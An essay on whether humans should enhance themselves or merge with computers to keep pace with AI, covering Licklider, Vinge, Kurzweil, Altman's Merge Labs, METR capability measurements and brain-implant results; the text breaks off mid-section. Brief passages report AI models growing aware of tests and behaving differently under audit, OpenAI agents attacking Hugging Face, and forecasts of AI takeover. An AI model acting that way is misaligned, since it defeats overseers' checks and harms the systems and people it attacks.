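# Should humans enhance themselves to keep pace with AI?

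## The proposal and the people who make it

Supporters of human enhancement as an answer to artificial intelligence argue that people should raise their own mental abilities, or join their brains to computers, because machines will otherwise overtake them. Some fear that people will lose their jobs, others that they will lose economic and political influence, and the most worried expect machines to end up deciding the future of the species. The proposed methods range from drugs and genetic engineering to electrodes in the brain. Lately the money has gone to linking brains with computers, including to companies that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped to found.

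An enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's abilities rather than treating illness or injury. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it keeps people within or close to what is currently possible for humans, and radical if it takes them far beyond that. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. A BCI that treats a paralysed man by letting him move a cursor would be an enhancement if a healthy programmer wore it to work faster.

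Strictly speaking, merging means joining a human mind and an AI system so closely that they think and act as one, which nobody has done. Many people in Silicon Valley who talk about "the merge" mean something looser, and much of the dispute depends on how loose their meaning is. The AI they have in mind is superhuman, meaning it would outperform the best humans at most intellectual work.

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from two older camps. Transhumanists think that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, and that many would benefit. Bioconservatives would refuse or ban some or all enhancement because they think it threatens something valuable in human life as it is. Neither view depends on AI. A transhumanist may want a better memory for its own sake, and someone with no transhumanist leanings might accept an implant as a lesser evil than falling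 behind AI.

### From partnership to rivalry

People hoped for a close partnership between brain and computer long before they feared losing to computers. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared the two to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, each unable to live without the other. He expected human brains and computers to be "coupled together very tightly" in not too many years. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and the machine would do the clerical work in between. His evidence was a 1957 log of his own working hours, which he admitted was a sample of one. About 85 per cent of the "thinking" time he logged went on getting into a position to think: hunting for data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form.

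Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He saw symbiosis as a long and creative interim before then, not as a defence against it. One group of military planners had guessed that machines would do little important thinking on their own before 1980, which he reckoned left about 15 years to enjoy the symbiosis, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

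Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed enhancing people's abilities without altering their brains. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems through artifacts, language, methods and training. He imagined an architect moving walls on a large screen while a computer "clerk" calculated whether sunlight reflected off a window would blind passing drivers. Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was the main limit on what people could do, and thought that better tools and better habits of using them could still help a great deal. If he was right, people can get much of what they want from enhancement without any change to the brain itself.

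The mathematician Vernor Vinge treated the partnership as one of several routes to greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce such intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. It might come from computers, from networks that "wake up" together with their users, from interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or from improvements to human biology. Vinge grouped the network and interface routes as "intelligence amplification" and judged them much easier than building a mind from nothing, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks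 on any existing written intelligence test.

That judgement now looks wrong in one respect, because the firms that sell capable AI did not first have to make anyone superhuman, and implants are still medical devices. Vinge could fairly reply that he counted the internet as intelligence amplification and thought it might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else on his list.

The physicist Stephen Hawking made the proposal famous in 2001, but in a garbled form. In *Hawking*, published in the Independent, Carrell (2001) reported that Hawking wanted humans genetically engineered so that computers would not overtake them. The report drew on an interview with the German magazine *Focus*, and Hawking's words were distorted in translation from English to German and back. For *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, Angelica (2001) obtained his original wording. He had called genetic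 engineering a slow process, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He thought "direct connections to the brain" were urgently needed so that computers would add to human intelligence.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had answered the garbled version within days. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) called genetic engineering through the birth cycle "absurdly slow" because machines would surpass human level before the first engineered generation grew up. He argued that gene therapy for adults would not be enough either, because any brain that DNA builds runs on electrochemical signals, and he put electronic circuits at 100 million times their speed. Kurzweil preferred nanobots, tiny robots that would enter the body without surgery and communicate by radio with neurons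 throughout the brain.

Kurzweil admitted in his reply that even nanobots would let people keep pace for only a couple more decades, until around the middle of the twenty-first century. Later enthusiasts tend to leave this out. After that, he wrote, the hybrid brain would be almost entirely nonbiological and the biological part "pretty trivial". He did not mind, because he regards machine intelligence as descended from human intelligence and so as the next step of one civilisation. His view offers no reassurance to readers who want the biological person to stay in charge. Kurzweil has since acted on the idea by becoming an adviser, in September 2026, to Subsense, a startup developing a brain interface that does not require surgery (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

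Hawking's emphasis moved too. In his last writings, published after his death and summarised in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), he predicted that genetically engineered superhumans would surpass everyone else. He still warned of AI with a will of its own, but in this forecast people lose their place to other people because of enhancement.

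### Musk, Altman and Merge Labs

Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known BCI company, in 2016. On January 28, 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive its implant, which lets him move a cursor by thinking. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, reports that Musk sees him as the start of a future in which humans and machines become one.

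Musk's general rationale is that people who don't merge with machines will count for very little. He has claimed that AI will soon reduce biological intelligence to less than 1 percent of all the intelligence on Earth, according to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026). For years he has publicly argued that the remedy is a faster connection to computers, since typing with thumbs and speaking are slow ways to get thoughts into them. The 1 percent figure is a forecast, though, and a small share of the total intelligence does not determine who gives the orders, just as the owners of a large company control it while supplying a tiny fraction of its brainpower.

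Altman made the fuller case, and made it early. Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog essay of 2017, held that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces are all going to happen unless humanity destroys itself first. He then reasoned from conflict. If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will fight, and what both would want is to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". The way out is to have one team, whose members care about everyone else's well-being. He put the choice in a phrase that people have quoted ever since: humans can be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or they can work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do.)

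Altman's short essay gives no reason why an AI system would want dominance, and his two options leave out the possibility that people build something less than a rival species. He also thinks the process "probably cannot be stopped", yet closes by asking for worldwide coordination. If governments could coordinate well enough to manage a merge, they might also be able to slow the AI development that makes a merge seem necessary.

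Nine years later, Altman helped found a company for this purpose, Merge Labs. It launched publicly on January 15, 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, and its backers include OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Three of the co-founders are scientists: Mikhail Shapiro of Caltech, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who had earlier set up the nonprofit Forest Neurotech. The other three are Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, who knew one another from Tools for Humanity, an identity-verification company. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity" and promises to help the company with scientific foundation models, which are large AI systems trained on research data.

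The founders explained their plans and motives in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Shapiro wants an interface that reaches many more neurons than existing devices do and is much less invasive. The team's first line of research pairs ultrasound with proteins that make neural activity easier to detect. Patients will come first, but the long-term aim is a product for the general public. Norman said that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". Blania traced his interest to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought might arrive very soon. He came to believe that a device to help people imagine and understand more is "equally important as AGI itself". After talking with scientists, he and his colleagues also concluded that no existing approach would lead to what they wanted. Most of the technology they need does not exist yet in usable form.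 The company talks of "decades rather than years", which is a problem for anyone who expects superhuman AI soon and wants the merge as protection against it.

These statements are milder than the 2017 essay. OpenAI writes of a "natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI, and Blania of creativity. Nobody at the launch warned that people who did not merge would fade away. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) came closer to the old theme, describing investors who expect that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. The difference matters for judging the proposal because a person can want a BCI simply because it would be useful or delightful, whereas the claim that people *should* enhance themselves to keep pace with AI requires a theory of what happens to those who don't.

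The same people can hold both motives. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes her move in July 2026 to Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn thoughts into text using sensors outside the skull. She predicts that in a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AI systems by thinking, and that the AI will feel like a joyful extension of its user, while others foresee a coworker whom people struggle desperately to keep up with. Altman also has a conflict of interest, because he runs a company that builds the systems people would have to keep pace with and co-founded another that hopes to supply the means of doing so. This is a reason to compare his claim that the process can't be stopped with someone else's account, though it doesn't refute the claim.

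### The argument and where critics attack it

Few of these writers set out their reasoning in steps. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Superhuman AI is coming.
2. When it comes, people without enhancement will lose something that matters: their jobs, their influence or control of the future.
3. Enhancement can prevent that loss.
4. Nothing better can prevent it.
5. So people should enhance themselves.

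Some opponents of **Premise 1** doubt that machine minds are possible; Vinge named Roger Penrose and John Searle as respected sceptics. Others accept that superhuman AI is possible but deny that it is inevitable. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, calls for boycotts, protests and regulation of AI companies, and insists that there is still time. Vinge had already argued that any advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. His argument applies to one country or company acting alone, but it is weaker against an agreement that the main competitors have reason to keep.

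Critics of premise 2 accept that machines will surpass people but deny that people must therefore lose what they care about. Licklider's calm concession is one example. Another is the engineer Eric Drexler's view, as Vinge reports it, that people could constrain superhuman systems with rules or physical confinement and use the results safely. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a system clearly less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. The central disagreement is over whether control depends on being the cleverest party, and enhancement enthusiasts mostly assume that it does.

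The oldest objection to the proposal concerns premise 3. In The Guardian's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001), Sue Mayer, the director of the policy group Genewatch, called it "naive" to think that genetic engineering would keep people ahead of computers. Kurzweil agreed with her about genes, and by his own dates the brain link only postpones the same result. Some supporters have retreated to a more careful claim. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024, the technology-policy writer Dean Ball judged augmentation "likely the only way" to keep up with the flood of information and invention that AI will release. He conceded that nobody knows whether it would work, but argued that humans may well lose their primacy if they do not try. If the premise is only that enhancement might work, the argument must also weigh what people would risk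 or give up by trying it.

People who favour slower AI development, better safeguards or a different division of the gains deny premise 4, and Engelbart's tools are a different kind of alternative. Bioconservatives can accept every forecast in the argument and still reject its conclusion, because they think enhancement would destroy the human life it was supposed to protect. Those who want only moderate enhancement object to radical enhancement for a similar reason. Critics who worry about coercion or an arms race focus on the word "people" in the conclusion. Enhancement may be prudent for one person once everyone else is doing it, yet leave all of them worse off than if none had started and give those who would rather decline no real choice. Ball, who supports the technology, said in Hyperdimensional that his greatest worry is that opting out may not be possible.

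People mean different things by a merge, though everything above assumes a single meaning. Altman counted both plugging electrodes into our brains and a future in which we "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people do and feeds determining how they feel. At the other end, Torres quotes him telling the *New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" is uploading brains into the cloud. On the loosest definition, hundreds of millions of people have already merged and premise 3 becomes a claim about phones and chatbots, but there is no evidence in the record that people who are fond of a chatbot have more say over what AI does than anyone else. On the strict definition, the premise is about a technology that might change the balance, but nobody has built it.

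Torres uses the loose sense of merging to argue the opposite. If relying on AI counts as merging, then students who have it write their essays are merging too, and they become dependent on it. Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment, and about two-thirds raised their hands. The show of hands measures only what students have heard about one another, and many of them could have had the same classmate in mind. Torres also claims that, by Altman's own account, the best case is that most people will be enslaved and then eliminated. This is unfair to Altman, because the best case in his 2017 essay is a single team that looks after all its members. But the essay doesn't explain how a person gets onto the team, or how friendship with a company's product would put them there.

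## What keeping pace would have to mean

People might want to keep pace with AI for at least four reasons: to stay employable, to understand what AI systems are doing, to keep control over them, or to keep a sense of agency and standing when machines do much of the thinking. Supporters of enhancement talk about these as a single goal, but each requires a different level of ability. Some of those levels rise with every new model while others stay fixed, and only a rising level can justify enhancing people repeatedly.

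### Work and income

To stay employable, a person has to do something that others will pay for and that a machine can't do as well for less. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1 percent gain in speed, and the six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. People were therefore still cheaper for ambitious improvements, though this was one task and METR calls its figure for human cost very uncertain. As models improve and get cheaper, the standard people must meet to compete in this kind of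 work will presumably rise.

People can also lose their jobs before any machine outperforms them. For *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answer shows how an employer might come to want fewer people, including good ones.

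Some jobs have a standard that does not rise as AI improves. Agar argues for an economy in which people do the work where feelings matter and machines do the data-intensive work, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Nicholas Agar*. A machine can count out pills and pour coffee, but he thinks we want nurses and baristas with minds like ours. A nurse meets that standard by being human, so a brain implant adds nothing. Agar accepts that people will have to insist on their relevance. The weak point of his proposal is whether customers will also insist on human workers once the machine's coffee costs a tenth as much.

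Income doesn't have to come from work. The philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri expects AI to create enormous wealth while leaving little demand for ordinary people's labour. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, he separates the income people would lose from the meaning, mastery, belonging and status that jobs also provide. Someone who owns shares in AI companies, or lives on a pension or a state transfer, can be comfortable without any competitive skill. A person who fears only poverty therefore needs a claim on what AI produces, and becoming cleverer is an indirect way to get one. Such a claim is only as safe as the institutions that honour it, so somebody has to keep control, though not necessarily the person who receives the money.

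### Understanding and control

People can often check a result they could not have produced, but checking gets harder as AI systems take on harder work, so the standard for understanding them rises. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of auditing models to get worse and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He proposes better instruments, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and limits that AI companies would not cross until they had those instruments. A more intelligent auditor might spot more, but would still be studying a system that can behave differently under audit.

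Control requires the authority to set goals, refuse deployment and stop a system, and enough understanding to know when to use that authority. It doesn't always require equal speed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October 2026 each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Yet people at OpenAI still set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). They also have to supervise closely, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*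 notes.

Slow supervision works when a decision can wait, but it is much less useful against an intrusion that unfolds in minutes, where people need automatic safeguards. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring.

A person can also understand AI without having control over it, or the reverse. METR's staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. They learned more about it than almost any outsider, but they had no power to change anything and couldn't publish some of their best evidence. A minister who can order a data centre to shut down may know almost nothing about what runs there.

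### Agency and standing

If agency means making plans and carrying them out in one's own life, present human ability is enough, as long as other people and machines leave room for it. Political standing doesn't depend on outperforming anyone either, since elections generally don't give more intelligent citizens more votes. Only people who want their ideas to be the ones that count would need greater ability as AI improves.

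Some of OpenAI's researchers are already close to that problem. Infobae reports that one who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra told the company that the main idea was their own but worked well only after the coding assistant Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their edge in ideas for long. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. These people have jobs, understand AI systems better than nearly anyone and have some authority over them, but none of that ensures they will remain the source of the ideas.

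The same worry applies to humanity as a whole. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing the future over to AI even if developers somehow built a superintelligence with good aims. People in that future might be rich and safe and still have lost what he wants to keep. It is hard to see how one person's implant would help, because the loss he has in mind is collective.

### How fast the machines are improving

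Where the standard does rise, the case for enhancement depends on how fast. The best-known measure is METR's task horizon. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an AI agent several times on each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length here measures difficulty for people, and the agent usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

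In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and at 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The pace depends heavily on where one starts counting:

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

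The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. The newer set gave a shorter time, partly because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones.

METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. To find a model's limit, it needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the other 26. It measured the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy" and insisted that the warning was serious. The noise doesn't imply that progress is slow. Ajeya Cotra,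 who works at METR, had guessed in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecasts were much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes for them between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the early growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but it can't explain the later growth from one hour to five. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the whole approach, citing unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of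 human testers. METR concedes much of the criticism about realism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times have as little background knowledge as a new hire.

In November 2026, METR's staff tried to address this with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks with automatic checks remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models lagged on tasks that require judgment. METR's employees considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on evaluation design, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar"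 to "borderline above the bar" in a year. People need judgment to oversee AI, so for now the standard may be rising more slowly for overseers than for programmers.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 percent success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. That fits METR's recent rates, but it is hardly independent confirmation,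 because the rule was derived from models that METR had measured.

The most striking recent figure comes from the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 percent of the overall speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz allows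 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could look at public models alone and see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

### Slower readings

Naam thinks the popular charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Using data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their agents, he calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's headline finding was that agents complete 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two findings are compatible because success falls gradually as real tasks get longer, so requiring 80 percent success instead of about half cuts the horizon from hours to minutes. An employer who can easily check results might be happy with an agent that succeeds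 half the time, but even 80 percent is poor for unsupervised work where a mistake would be serious.

OpenAI's figures show rapid change. From March to October, agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 percent. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 percent, higher than their March rate on the shorter tasks. OpenAI warns that part of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Success also still varies by task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for some kinds of coding. Naam finds that the length of tasks agents can complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

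### When AI might surpass people

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people act to slow development. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed.

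The wait could also be much longer. Mowshowitz warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027, because past measurements are noisy and a small change in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date by a lot. Naam's figures are evidence against the earliest dates, but the size of the gap he found matters less than the rate of growth. If horizons in real work doubled every four months, they would reach the level of today's extrapolations in under two years. His case for a longer wait therefore depends on the slower growth he finds, and his comparison covers only June to October.

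The case for enhancement depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. If the forecasts of an early arrival are right, the interface that Merge Labs expects to take decades would come too late to protect anyone. A wait of decades might leave time for implants, but it would also leave time for laws and safeguards that don't involve changing anyone's brain.

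## What brain-computer interfaces can and cannot add

Dozens of people already use brain implants to move a cursor or speak. The implants detect the signals the brain produces when a person tries to move, and turn them into commands for a machine. They would help a healthy person keep pace with AI only if expressing thoughts were the slow part of human work. The slow part might instead be taking in information or thinking.

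### How an implant produces a cursor movement or a word

To fit Neuralink's implant, a surgeon removed a circle of Noland Arbaugh's skull so that the company's robot could sew fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The threads carry electrodes that sit right against the neurons, as Vance's profile describes. When a neuron fires, its voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode detects the jump. The implant, a disc the size of a quarter, sends the data wirelessly to a computer.

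The software can't infer what the person wants from one jump, so it needs examples. In a calibration session, the person watches a target on a screen and tries to move a hand towards it. The software counts the jumps on each electrode over short intervals and finds which patterns go with an attempt to move left, right, up or down. After calibration, it uses the latest pattern to estimate the intended direction and speed many times a second, and moves the cursor to match while the person watches and corrects. Within minutes, Neuralink's users move the cursor where they want without thinking about the hand, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's summary of the company's own publications.

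Speech implants work in much the same way, with electrodes in the brain area that coordinates the lips, tongue and jaw. Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. According to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave him four small arrays with a total of 256 electrodes. When Harrell tries to say a sentence, software translates his neural activity into phonemes, the basic sounds of English, and assembles these into words. It uses statistics about ordinary English to choose between words that sound alike. A synthetic voice modelled on recordings of Harrell from before his illness then reads the sentence aloud.

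So the implant detects commands that the brain sends to the mouth, which is far from reading thoughts in general. Neuralink has gone a little further. In its speech trial, VOICE, one participant trained the software first by miming words and then by only thinking them, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Brain Implant Helps Speech-Impaired Man Speak First Words* (2026). He still had to put his thoughts into words, and the software has nothing to decode if someone hasn't worked out what to say.

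### What Merge Labs would do differently

Electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect only the neurons near them. Pushing them deeper can damage tissue, and scarring can weaken the signal over time. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that the company wants to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres deep and show details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that wide holds a few dozen neurons, so ultrasound is coarser than an electrode beside a single cell, but it can cover almost the whole brain.

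Ultrasound builds an image from echoes. Without help, it mostly shows changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of the neurons by a second or more. Merge Labs hopes to get a faster and clearer signal from reporter proteins, which would sit in the neurons and change the echo when the neurons are active. Mikhail Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech has been developing an ultrasound counterpart to the fluorescent proteins that let neuroscientists watch active cells light up in animals. A complete system would probably work like this:

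1. A gene therapy carries the instructions for the protein into neurons across the brain.
2. The neurons make the protein.
3. A device sends in pulses of ultrasound and records the echoes.
4. Software works out from the echoes which groups of neurons are active, and a decoder turns the pattern into a command.

Ultrasound can also alter neural activity, so the company might eventually use it to write to the brain as well as read from it.

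The first step, delivering the proteins, is the furthest from working. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Merge Labs hasn't even confirmed that it would use gene therapy. The ultrasound hardware also needs breakthroughs to become both small and powerful enough, though Forest Neurotech, the nonprofit that two of Merge Labs' founders came from, has already imaged patients' brains with ultrasound chips. An early device might rest on the dura, the membrane around the brain, which would still require opening the skull. Even if a later version sat outside the head, a healthy customer might have to accept new genes in their neurons, which some people will find more alarming than an implanted wire.

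### What implants have achieved in people

Neuralink had 21 participants in late January 2026 and more than 30 by November 25, when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a pivotal trial (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). Pivotal trials are late-stage trials that can support an application for approval. This one will test how well people with ALS can control digital devices with the implant. Neuralink didn't say how many people it would enrol. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to test an implant is not approval of the implant.

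Researchers often measure cursor control by asking people to click on one square in a grid. Picking one square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can identify it. A person who clicks the correct square every second without mistakes therefore sends 10 bits per second. Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10, and that several of its participants have reached that range. In October 2026 it claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second, better than most people without a motor impairment, according to the iXBT report *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). However, the record is the best result among implant users, so it is not surprising that it exceeds the average for mouse users.

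The software has also improved in less visible ways that probably matter more to users. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants, which cut calibration for some of them from 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which the company moved a model from one participant to another, keeping 99 percent of its settings fixed, and the model still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. If this holds up more widely, new users may not need a decoder trained from scratch.

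Speech decoding has progressed faster. The first decoder to work for a person with speech paralysis, in 2021, had a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024). Two systems from 2023 handled many more words but got about one in four wrong.

| Team | Reported | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
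| Stanford | 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| UC San Francisco | 2023 | 78 | about 25% | 1,024 |
| UC Davis | 2024 | about 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink | 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

The Neuralink result is impressive if it holds up, but the evidence is thin. The result comes from one participant in his first week with the implant. According to ifeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), Neuralink released it on October 28 through social media and a medical conference, without a peer-reviewed paper. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, 江流川 (2026) asks whether 75 was a peak or an average, whether the company set the sentences in advance, and how accurate the system would be in free conversation. Neuralink hasn't said. The trial is meant to include only about six people, and its main purpose is to record any harm from the device or surgery over 12 months.

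Harrell's results are slower but much better documented. In his first session, the system got 99.6 percent of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. With 125,000 words it began at 90.2 percent and later held at 97.5, according to Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024). A June 2026 follow-up in *Nature Medicine* covers 19 months of home use, totaling more than 3,800 hours, or six to seven hours a day, and over 180,000 sentences. Harrell has gone back to full-time work as an environmental advocate.

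In controlled tests, the system now gets more than 99 percent of words right. Ordinary conversation has no script to check against, so Harrell rates the sentences himself and can correct them with a cursor, as NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) describes. His options include "one word wrong" and "mostly correct", according to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026). The system's measured accuracy in everyday use therefore depends partly on his judgement, though he is best placed to know what he meant.

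Implants also fail. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out of position after the operation. Neuralink changed its methods and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. By its own account, the company has recorded no serious adverse event caused by the device. Signals can also weaken over the years, and even a good decoder makes mistakes. At Neuralink's reported error rate, about one word in 17 is wrong, and a missing "not" can reverse an instruction to a nurse.

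### Is bandwidth the bottleneck?

On October 30, two days after the speech result, Musk predicted in a post that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing within a few years (reproduced in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*, 2026). Neuralink has published no figure to support this prediction. A faster connection would matter only if people had more to communicate than they can already convey by speaking or using their hands, and there is evidence that they don't.

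Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a human being gets through about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion. The estimate for typing is a short sum. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word has about five characters, and each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter:

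2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

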